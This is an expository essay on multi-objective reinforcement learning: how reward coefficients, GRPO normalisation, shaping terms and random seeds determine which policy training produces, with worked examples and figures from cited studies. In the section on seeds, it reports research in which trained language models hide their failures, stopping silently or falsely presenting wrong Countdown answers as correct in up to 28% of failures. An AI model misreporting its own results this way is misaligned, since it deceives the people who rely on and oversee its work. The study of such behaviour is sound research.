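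*V* consists of straight pieces because it is the upper edge of a finite set of lines. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains why they can be ignored here. Once the weights are fixed, the weighted sum is a single reward, and a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic policy among its best. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. One policy stays best along each straight piece, and another becomes best at each corner.

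With three or more terms, the switch points become boundaries between regions of weightings. These regions have no holes or dents, because a policy that is best at two weightings is also best at every weighting on the line between them.

Raising the weight on one term, with the other coefficients fixed, can never lower the best policy's return on that term. Suppose policy A is best before the change and policy B is best after it. B's weighted return was no higher than A's before the change and is no lower after it. Only the weight on this term has changed, so B must earn at least as much on the term as A does. A heavier safety penalty will therefore produce a robot that is at least as safe on the measured term, provided training finds the best policy. The size of the change is not guaranteed, and the true return can move in either direction. In the example, it rises from 1 to 8 and then falls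 to 2.

The policies on either side of a switch point may choose the same action in almost every state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove for discounted returns that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring deterministic policies differ in the action they take in a single state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a similar result for long-run averages. A different action in one state can still change the return vector a great deal. For example, a robot that turns right instead of left at the depot gate may spend the rest of the trip on another route.

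Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) give an even smaller example in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. An agent on a grid earns *cx*, where *x* is its horizontal position. It should go right for every positive *c* and left for every negative one, so the best policy changes only when *c* changes sign. They describe the best policy as generally continuous in the reward, with occasional jumps. Gradual change is possible when the agent has many intermediate options. Suppose a city divides ten whole units of production between two needs and values each need at the logarithm of one plus the units it receives. With weight *w* on the first need and 1 − *w* on the second, the first should get close to 12*w* − 1 units, which means five units at *w* = 0.5 and six at *w* = 0.6. The best division still changes in jumps, but each jump moves only one unit.

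Return vectors also help locate the switch points efficiently. Training at *w* = 0 gives idle, and training at *w* = 1 gives reckless. Their lines cross at 0.5, and training there gives balanced, whose line crosses the other two at 4/11 and 2/3. Training at those two weights yields nothing better, so the search is complete after five runs. An evenly spaced grid of weights would only bracket the switch points, and could miss a policy that is best over a narrow range. However, the method assumes the ideal learner. A real learner may find nothing better at a crossing only because training got stuck.

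### Does value have a gradient in the weights?

In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) wanted to avoid retraining an agent for every new weighting. They state a theorem that the best attainable value has a gradient with respect to the weights whenever the rewards are finite, and conclude that both value and policy change smoothly with the weights.

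The three-policy example contradicts the theorem. It needs only one state with three actions, which give rewards of (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10) and then end the episode, so every reward is finite. As *w* rises through 2/3, the best value changes from 6 + *w* to 10*w* and its slope jumps from 1 to 10, so it has no gradient at 2/3. The slope also jumps at 4/11, from −10 to 1. The gradient still fails to exist if the two coefficients are treated as independent, as Kusari and How do. If the safety coefficient stays at 1/3 and the speed coefficient rises through 2/3, the slope jumps from 7 to 10.

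Their proof shows that the change in value divided by the change in a weight has an upper bound. This bound limits how fast value can change, but a gradient exists only if the ratio approaches the same limit from both sides. For example, the function |*x*| never has a slope steeper than 1, yet it has no slope at zero. Kusari and How restrict their conclusions to problems with a convex Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs defined below, but the theorem still fails for the three policies because they form a convex front.

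The best policy's value is continuous in the weights, and away from the switch points its gradient is that policy's return vector. Interpolating value between trained weightings can therefore work well. In a small gridworld, Kusari and How computed values for per-step penalties from 0 to 0.5 at intervals of 0.1, then predicted the values at four penalties in between. The mean squared errors ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.0009. At a penalty of 0.6, outside that range, the error was 0.05.

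Accurate predictions of value don't imply accurate predictions of behaviour. In the three-policy example, the best weighted return is 6.6 at *w* = 0.6 and 7.0 at *w* = 0.7. Using their average, 6.8, as a prediction for *w* = 0.65 gives a figure 2% above the correct 6.65. Averaging the true returns at the same two weights gives a prediction of 5, whereas the correct figure is 8.

### Policies that no weighting makes best

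One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. A fourth policy, cautious, has return vector (4, 7.5). None of the original three dominates it, because it is safer than reckless and balanced and faster than idle. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and here it contains all four.

Cautious has a weighted return of 7.5 − 3.5*w*. It beats idle only when *w* is above 0.385 and beats balanced only when *w* is below 0.333, so it is never best. It comes closest at *w* = 4/11, where its return is 0.14 below the highest. If its true return were 9, cautious would be the best robot available, but the engineers could not obtain it with any weight from 0 to 1.

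*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* defines a convex coverage set as a set that includes a best policy for every weighting and leaves out any policy that is never best. In the example, this set consists of the reckless, balanced and idle policies. The survey also describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but a smaller total amount. The owner may prefer the mixed site, perhaps to satisfy two clients, even though no set of prices per kilo makes it the most valuable.

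Cautious drops off the Pareto front if the robot can choose between policies at random. If it picks balanced with 60% probability and idle with 40% before each trip, its average return vector is (4.2, 7.6), which is better than cautious on both terms. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that, in general, the front is the same as the set of policies that are best for some weighting once stochastic policies are allowed.

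Luo and Pappas show that the robot can blend two neighbouring policies by randomising only in the state where they differ, instead of choosing one policy at random for a whole trip. The right probability depends on how much time each policy spends in that state. If the first policy spends 10% of its time there and the second spends 30%, an even blend of their long-run averages requires taking the first policy's action there only 25% of the time.

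Even with mixing, no weighting makes a particular blend uniquely best. The 60:40 mixture is best only at *w* = 4/11, where it ties with idle, balanced and every other blend of the two. It also beats cautious only on the measured terms. Its true return is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, well short of the 9 that cautious might have earned. Some decisions also should not be made at random, such as the survey's example of choosing a patient's treatment.

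The same gap occurs in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, used a version with three undominated outcomes: a treasure of 1 after 3 steps, 26.25 after 5 steps, or 100 after 7. No positive weights make the middle outcome best. A fair coin toss between the other two gives an average treasure of 50.5 in the same average time. With weights that sum to 1, the best outcome switches straight from the first to the last when the weight on treasure reaches about 0.04. (The switch comes so early partly because the treasure values are large numbers compared with the step counts.)

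Nguyen reached the middle outcome by changing the formula so that the agent counted any treasure above 20 as 20 and then weighted treasure and time equally. This gives the three outcomes scores of −1, 7.5 and 6.5. In the robot example, a rule that maximises safety subject to a speed return of at least 4 would select the cautious policy from the four, which tuning the coefficients in a linear sum could not do.

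### How randomness smooths the steps

To encourage exploration, many training algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions random. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that without this bonus, the best value is a piecewise linear function of the weights, and that with it, the function has a continuous gradient.

A simplified model shows how this works. Instead of always following the policy with the higher weighted return, the robot chooses between reckless and balanced with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choice is, much as λ did for the language model's three answers. The reckless share is then

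1 / (1 + exp(−(9*w* − 6)/τ))

because the two scores differ by 10*w* − (6 + *w*) = 9*w* − 6. With τ = 0.1, this gives:

| Weight on speed | Reckless share | Expected true return | Slope of the smoothed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | 18% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.70 | 95% | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The slope now varies continuously between 1 and 10, so a gradient exists everywhere. In practice the switch remains, because most of the change happens between *w* = 0.64 and *w* = 0.69. An experiment that compared *w* = 0.60 with *w* = 0.75 could not distinguish this curve from a true step. At τ = 1 the step would almost disappear, with reckless shares of 46% at *w* = 0.65 and 57% at *w* = 0.70.

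At *w* = 2/3, the robot follows the balanced policy on half its trips and the reckless policy on the other half, so its expected true return of 5 is an average of the two policies' returns.

### Trained agents under different weightings

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) introduces Minecart, an environment in which it is possible to map which policy is best under each weighting. A cart mines two kinds of ore, sells them at its base and burns fuel on the way. Each ore has a weight, and so does fuel. The possible weightings divide into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, the weight on fuel is high enough that the cart should collect nothing. The other six form three pairs: two favour the first ore, two favour the second, and two favour quick collection of either. Within each pair, the cart should accelerate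 less in the region where fuel has the higher weight. Moving from one region to another can therefore change the cart's destination or only how hard it accelerates.

An agent that Nguyen trained on the mountain-car problem learned to do nothing. The car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so it has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain energy. The reward has three terms, which deduct a point for every time step, every backward acceleration and every forward acceleration. Nguyen tried six weightings, given here in the order (time, backward, forward), and reported that the agent may learn always to choose the null action if the weight on time is too low. This happened with the weightings (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1).

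In all three cases the weight on time was zero, so doing nothing earned a return of zero, the highest possible. Under (0, 0.5, 0.5), doing nothing is the only best policy, because any acceleration is penalized. Under the other two weightings, acceleration in one direction isn't penalized, so doing nothing only ties for best. For the parcel robot that stayed in its depot, by contrast, inactivity scored worst. An agent's inactivity therefore doesn't show whether it has found the best policy for its reward.

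Doing nothing can be the best policy even when time has some weight. In an invented example, a competent car escapes after 60 steps, with 10 backward and 40 forward accelerations, while an idle car uses the full 100 steps. If the two acceleration terms share the remaining weight equally and there is no discounting, escaping beats idling only when the weight on time exceeds 0.385.

Nguyen trained a separate agent for each of these weightings. Another approach is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, varying them from episode to episode, so that a user can set them afterwards. Such a network has to reproduce the jumps itself. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, tested this in a simulated city where an agent allocates resources to competing needs. Their Problem 0 has smooth logarithmic objectives, while Problems 1a to 1c have objectives with spikes, oscillations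 or thresholds. The main measure, normalised hypervolume, compares the region of return space that the agent's solutions dominate with the region that the true front dominates, so 1 is a perfect score. The table gives means over five seeds, with standard deviations for the first method, which is based on the algorithm PPO:

| Problem | Hypervolume, PPO-based | Hypervolume, Pareto Set Learning | Ordering score, PPO-based |
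|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (smooth) | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1a (sharp) | 0.696 ± 0.079 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| 1b (sharp) | 0.696 ± 0.122 | 0.887 | 0.982 |
| 1c (sharp, sparse) | 0.282 ± 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.955 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that sharp objectives can create large jumps between neighbouring points on the front, which are hard to predict from a smoothly varying input. The results fit this account, and they also varied more across seeds on the sharp problems. But Pareto Set Learning, a rival method, did much better on 1a and 1b, so jumps alone do not explain the PPO-based agent's low scores there. Problem 1c also combines several difficulties, including rewards that stay at zero until production passes a threshold. The PPO-based agent was trained with smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, a nonlinear formula, because weighted sums cannot reach every part of these fronts. The experiment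 therefore does not test the switch points of a weighted sum, though it supports the general point that jumps are hard to learn.

The ordering score measures whether an objective's return rises with its weight. It is a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On Problems 1a to 1c it stayed above 0.95, so returns mostly moved in the right direction even where the agent missed much of the front. On Problem 6c, the largest version of the city, a graph-based network found a wide range of good solutions, with a hypervolume of 33.7 million against 7.9 million for a plain network. But its ordering score was only 0.54, against 0.82 for the plain network, so the user's weights had almost no effect on which solution it produced.

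de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, examined this problem term by term in three games. They gave the agent 30 evenly spaced weightings and correlated the rank of each weight with the rank of the corresponding return. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three terms. When the researchers switched the weights in the middle of a game to reward only rotation, the agent visibly rotated its pieces more often. In a team battle game, the correlation was 0.74 for experience points but 0.06 for towers. In Snake, it was 0.96 for the death term, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for corpses.

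Standard measures did not reveal these failures. An ordinary PPO agent, which did not receive the weights, had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned agent in both Snake and the battle game.

A correlation near zero does not necessarily indicate a fault, since one policy may be best over most of the range, which leaves the return flat. A clearly negative correlation is more likely to indicate one, because raising one weight while keeping the others in proportion cannot lower the best policy's return on that term. An ideal learner should therefore not produce a strong negative correlation over evenly spread weightings, however badly the designers chose the terms. This assumes that the rest of the environment, including any other players, does not change with the weights. The corpse result thus suggests a failure of training more than a feature of the reward, although de las Heras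 Molins and colleagues also mention reward design as a possible cause. They trained 30 agents per method and reported the best runs, so the correlations do not show how much the agents' response to the weights varies between seeds.

The most useful weight can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with the reward. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) used a weighted sum to steer an already trained robot policy, and varied the size of the steering steps. A weight of 1 worked best at a step size of 8, but its success rate fell to 55.6% at 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step sizes but did worse at the smallest. For an ideal learner, which has no step size, the switch points depend only on the return vectors.

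## Why the weight set by the designer differs from its effect in training

For an ideal learner, the coefficients and return vectors determine which policy is best. A real training algorithm works from a few sampled episodes or answers at a time, so a reward term affects the policy only through the updates computed from those samples. The term's influence on those updates is its effective weight, which can be much larger or smaller than its coefficient in the reward formula and can even have the opposite sign.

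Suppose a language model answers one question four times. Each answer gets 1 point if it is correct, plus 0.1 for every hundred tokens it is under a length limit.

| Answer | Correct? | Hundreds of tokens saved | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1.22 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 30 | 3 | +1.22 |

The coefficient on correctness is ten times the one on length, yet the update makes a correct answer less likely and a wrong answer more likely. One way to put a number on this is to ask how much of the variation in the total reward *R* comes from each term:

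share of term *k* = *w*ₖ · Cov(*r*ₖ, *R*) / Var(*R*)

The shares add up to 100%. In the table, length has a share of 150% and correctness has −50%, so the correct answers tend to have lower totals. If the designer measured length in thousands of tokens instead of hundreds and kept the coefficient at 0.1, correctness would have a share of 123% and length −23%, and both correct answers would have positive advantages.

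### Units and scale

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2020) isolates the effect of reward scale in a problem with a single decision. The agent goes left, up or right, and each action gives two rewards (left gives 1 and 4). With weights of (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the trained policies went up, right and left respectively. Multiplying the first reward by 20 while keeping the same weights made the policy go right under all three weightings, even when the second reward's weight was nine times the first's.

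Multiplying a reward by 20 is the same as multiplying its coefficient by 20. The weighting (0.1, 0.9) had therefore become (2, 0.9), or (0.69, 0.31) when normalized to sum to 1. An ideal learner would have changed its policy too, because the multiplication moved the weighting past a switch point. A coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the units and typical size of its reward term.

Their remedy replaces the weights with limits on how far each reward may move the policy in one update. When a reward is multiplied by 20, the algorithm divides it by a temperature that is also 20 times larger, so the policy stays the same. On a simulated humanoid that learned to run while keeping its movements small, the researchers made the penalty on movement ten times larger. Policies trained with limits still ran well, but those trained on weighted sums no longer did. On a motion-capture task with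 five mostly compatible rewards, however, the weighted sums covered a larger hypervolume. But the researchers trained only a handful of policies for each method.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also changed how the weighted-sum agent estimated returns in the running task, while keeping the reward and the range of weights fixed. The original agent estimated the expected return on each term separately and then added the estimates. With a single estimate of the weighted total instead, the policies earned similar task reward but incurred about twice the movement penalty, and hypervolume fell from 26 million to 2.2 million. The two designs are equivalent for an ideal learner, so the difference must come from training.

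### How GRPO cancels the size of a reward gap

With two answers per question, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a surprising effect. Let the better answer's reward exceed the other's by *d*. The mean lies halfway between them, so the deviations are +*d*/2 and −*d*/2. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by *n* − 1 = 1, is

√((*d*/2)² + (*d*/2)²) = *d*/√2

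The advantages are therefore ±(*d*/2) / (*d*/√2) = ±1/√2, or ±0.7071, whatever the size of *d*. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the same convention. Software that divides by *n* gives ±1 instead, and *d* cancels there too. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the gap is tiny as well.)

With two answers, a coefficient matters only if it changes which answer ranks higher. Suppose correctness has a coefficient of 1, and one answer is correct but long while the other is wrong but short. Length coefficients of 0.01 and 0.99 produce the same update, and a coefficient of 1.01 reverses it. If both answers are correct, length alone determines the update, so the shorter answer gets +0.7071 even at a coefficient of 0.01.

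Larger groups retain more information about the size of the gaps, but the strength of the signal still depends on the group. When a correct answer earns one point, the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* gives it an advantage of +2.47 if it is the only correct answer among eight, but +0.35 if seven of the eight are correct.

A reward term that is the same for every answer in the group has no effect on the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes it. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) suggests that a format reward which quickly reaches its maximum dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. This is a common explanation of why format rewards cause trouble, but if every answer in the group earns the format reward, it doesn't affect the advantages, even though it makes up much of the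 total. The format reward competes with the accuracy reward earlier in training, while some answers still have the wrong format.

The opposite case, in which one term supplies nearly all the spread in reward within a group, is more dangerous. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that normalisation then cancels that term's coefficient. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, a small bonus for partial progress determines the whole update, and reducing its coefficient from 1 to 0.01 barely changes that update.

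*CorrGRPO* (2026) writes the variance of the total reward as the sum of the terms' variances and covariances. A term measured on a large scale dominates this sum and shrinks the advantages from the others. Terms that rise together also shrink the advantages, while terms that trade off against each other enlarge them. GRPO recalculates the variance for every group, so the effective weights change between prompts and during training.

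Normalisation also amplifies noise. If a reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, GRPO scales these differences up to the same size as real differences in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

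### Normalising each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how GRPO normalises a sum of several rewards. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two answers, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 whether the totals are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). An answer paired with a complete failure therefore gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one requirement or both. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends this to continuous rewards for image captions. If the other captions in the group stay the same, GRPO gives equal advantages to an accurate but incomplete caption and a complete but less accurate one whenever their weighted totals are equal.

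GDPO normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its coefficient, adds the results and rescales the sums over the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the pair of total rewards (0, 2) gets advantages of ±1.4142, and the pair (0, 1) gets ±0.7071. Every reward that varies within the group has the same spread when its coefficient is applied, so its effective weight is closer to the one the designer set.

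This is partly a change of objective. A weighted sum ranks answers with equal totals equally, so GRPO follows the designer's formula when it treats them alike. GDPO instead gives more credit for a quality that is rare in the group. However, GDPO does not always separate equal totals, which Liu and colleagues overlook. With two equally weighted rewards, the advantages are zero whenever all the totals in a group are the same. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages for three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but the separately normalized values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when the coefficients are equal.

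The main comparison trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs per method:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
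| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scores better on every measure, but the averages are reported without their spread, and the larger model's 0.6-point difference in format could easily be due to chance. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) provides some independent support from image generation. Training on either prompt faithfulness or a preference score alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

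GRPO without the standard deviation scored 0%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to instability. Scale may also have contributed, since the correctness reward can differ by six points between answers and the format reward by only one. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance within a group, but when all the answers are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format gap to full size, which doesn't happen without the division.

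### Changing a coefficient with little effect

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lower coefficient makes a model care less about a reward that is easy to earn. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The coefficient on correctness stayed at 1, while the one on length was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In a second version, the length reward was conditioned on correctness, so only correct answers could earn it. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, both in per cent:

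| Length coefficient | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Before training, the model exceeded the length limit on 85.6% of answers and was 55.4% accurate. With the plain length reward under GRPO, cutting the coefficient to a quarter raised the share of answers over the limit only from 2.1% to 4.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that training mostly improves the easier reward, almost regardless of its coefficient, unless the coefficient is small enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. Their training curves for a smaller model fit this account, with the length reward reaching its maximum within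 about 100 steps while correctness fell and then recovered.

However, the return vectors suggest a simpler explanation for the final behaviour. Of the two GRPO models trained with a coefficient of 0.25, the one with the conditioned reward is correct 3.5 points more often but within the limit 46.3 points less often. It would score higher on the plain reward only if the length coefficient were below 3.5/46.3, or about 0.08. All four coefficients in the experiment are well above that, so even an ideal learner choosing between these two policies would always pick the one with short answers. This estimate is rough because it uses test problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Training cut answers off at 8,000, which probably made long answers even less valuable. A sweep that included coefficients of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 would have been more informative.

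Making the length reward conditional on correctness changes the reward in a way that adjusting its coefficient cannot. Without the condition, short wrong answers earn the length reward, so a group of wrong answers pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength. With it, every answer in that group earns zero and the group has no effect. The coefficient mattered more once the reward was conditional. Under GRPO, the share of long answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the coefficient fell. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change came between coefficients of 1.0 and 0.75. Designers who add the condition must accept more long answers. Liu and colleagues don't state how many runs they made at each setting, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

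### Inert terms and unwritten ones

A reward term can also have a nonzero coefficient and almost no effect on training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with a reward that included a bonus for reaching milestones in the solution. The bonus was zero 96.7% of the time. It accounted for 4.7% of the advantage mass (roughly, the total size of the advantages) and never changed the sign of an advantage, so it never made an answer more likely that would otherwise have become less likely. Yang calls the term inert and treats the two runs that used it as ordinary training on final answers. Describing these runs as a test of milestone rewards would be misleading, however well the model did.

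Conversely, something with no coefficient can have a large effective weight. Yang's main run rewarded only correct final answers and cut each answer off at 12,000 tokens. An unfinished answer received no reward, so finishing in time became part of the objective. Whether an answer finished explained 48% of the variance in reward within groups early in training and 21% later, when most answers finished. Finishing is also useful on every problem, so its effects add up over a batch, whereas the knowledge needed for one problem may not help with the next. On held-out problems, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.26. The share of answers that finished rose from 39% to 69%, while accuracy among finished answers stayed at 38%.

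### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often add a bonus for progress because the main reward comes too rarely to learn from. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. In the form given by *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), the designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), the potential, to each state, and pays

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

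for each move from state *s* to state *s*′. For the parcel robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the door, so that moving closer earns a bonus and moving away costs about as much. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and discounting makes the two cancel. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, where *s*₀ is the starting state. No policy can change that amount. The bonus can therefore have a coefficient of 0.1 or 1,000 without affecting the ranking of policies. The theorem also shows that no other kind of bonus based on state transitions carries this guarantee in every environment.

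Shaping can still change what the agent learns in a limited time. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows this for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Adding the shaping bonus has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potential. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the proof requires an agent that chooses actions by their relative values. For such an agent, multiplying the bonus by 1,000 is like starting with estimates 1,000 times as large, so a misleading potential could take a very long time to unlearn.

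Even a perfect potential may not help much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set each square's potential in a 25-by-25 gridworld to the best return obtainable from that square. After shaping, the best action in each square is worth zero and every other action is worth less. An agent whose estimates all start at zero can't distinguish the best action from a bad one it hasn't tried. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the best action's estimate rises above the others as soon as the agent tries it.

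The effect of shaping also depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. In basic GRPO, all the answers to one prompt start from the same state, so the potential-based bonus adds the same total to each and drops out of the advantages, which makes its effective weight zero. Other implementations score individual steps. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes one that pools up to 200 steps from four episodes and normalises them together. The researchers measured advantages of 5 to 9 for single unusual steps, whereas normalising four whole episodes can give at most 1.5. A shaping term can therefore dominate the updates even though its contribution to the return is bounded.

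### What to log for each term

None of these effects is visible in a plot of total reward. Experimenters can measure most of them cheaply if they store each sample's score on every term before applying the coefficients. For each term, they should then log at regular intervals:

- its mean, range and standard deviation in its own units;
- the proportion of groups in which it varies at all;
- its share of the variance in total reward within those groups, using the formula above;
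- how often removing it would change the sign of a sample's advantage;
- for a conditioned term, how often samples meet the condition.

The same logging should cover unrewarded properties, such as length and whether the answer finished. The run record should also include the normalisation rule, including which samples it pools, whether it divides by *n* or *n* − 1, and what constant it adds. If two weightings produce nearly the same shares and the same signs, changing the coefficient has barely affected the updates, and any difference in behaviour between the two runs needs another explanation.

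## Why the same reward produces different policies across seeds

Two training runs with the same reward, normalisation rule and other settings can still produce different policies because their seeds differ. In *Why2Speak*, each accuracy run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls, but the sign of the effect differed between seeds.

Different seeds initially produce only small differences between runs, but these can become lasting for three reasons. The reward may rank several policies equally or almost equally, so nothing pushes the runs toward the same one. Training may settle on a worse policy before it has explored the better one enough. Runs that behave alike in every training situation may also act differently in a new one.

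### Ties and near-ties

If a robot can pass a fountain on the left or the right equally quickly and safely, no weighting of speed and safety determines which side it takes. Near-ties have almost the same effect. At *w* = 0.66 in the three-policy example, the balanced policy has a proxy return of 6.66 and the reckless one 6.60, so a run that ends with the reckless policy earns less than 1% below the balanced policy's return.

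Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a tie with more serious consequences: whether a language model admits that its answer is wrong. The model had to solve Countdown puzzles by combining four numbers to reach a target. It first learned to report its failures by imitating examples, and then trained for 300 steps with GRPO on a reward for correct answers alone. The researchers repeated the GRPO stage with different seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the runs:

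| Model | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34% to 49% | 26% to 90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38% to 49% | 7% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 30% to 62% | 6% to 63% |

The 32B model had no imitation stage and reported failures because the prompt told it to, so the variation does not depend on learning the habit by imitation. Its figures come from a cautious automatic detector, and an estimate calibrated by blind reading put the range at 17% to 100%. When the smaller Qwen model did not report a failure, it either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

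A wrong answer earns nothing whether or not the model admits the error, so two policies that differ only in how often they admit errors have the same expected return. The sampled updates still affect how often the model admits errors. When some answers in a group are correct, each wrong answer has a negative advantage, and GRPO makes all its tokens less likely. This makes admissions less likely when the wrong answer includes one and more likely when it doesn't. These effects cancel on average but not necessarily in any single run, and the reward does not correct a run that has drifted.

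This explanation is probably incomplete. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from the penalty, and the admission rate rose by 0.19 on average. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding reliably made the runs more alike. The same network parameters produce both the reasoning and the admission, so learning to solve puzzles may also change how the model reports failures.

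As in Breakout, rounding differences alone can make runs diverge. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces. In exact arithmetic the updates would have been identical, so the runs differed only in rounding. Across six divisions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%. Repeating one division gave identical results in all five attempts.

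Runs can also diverge late in training. Ten runs continued from the same complete training state at step 150, with only the random sampling changed. By step 300, their admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation was 0.10, so many restored states led to much less variation.

To find out whether admitting failure is unusually unstable, Feng and colleagues also trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question." When no cue in the prompt determined its use, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then added a marker to each prompt, A or B, and trained the model to use the phrase only after A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. The phrase's stability therefore depended on how firmly training had tied it to a cue.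 This instability isn't universal, since smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

### How an early choice can become permanent

Seeds can also matter when one policy is clearly better. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a two-armed bandit, a task with one state and two actions, called arms. The better arm always gives a reward of 1 and the worse arm always gives 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the better arm with probability *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

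The agent learns by natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that, in this task, divides each update by the probability of the arm drawn. With step size α and baseline *b*, the new parameter is

θ + α(1 − *b*)/*p* after a draw of the better arm

θ + α*b*/(1 − *p*) after a draw of the worse arm

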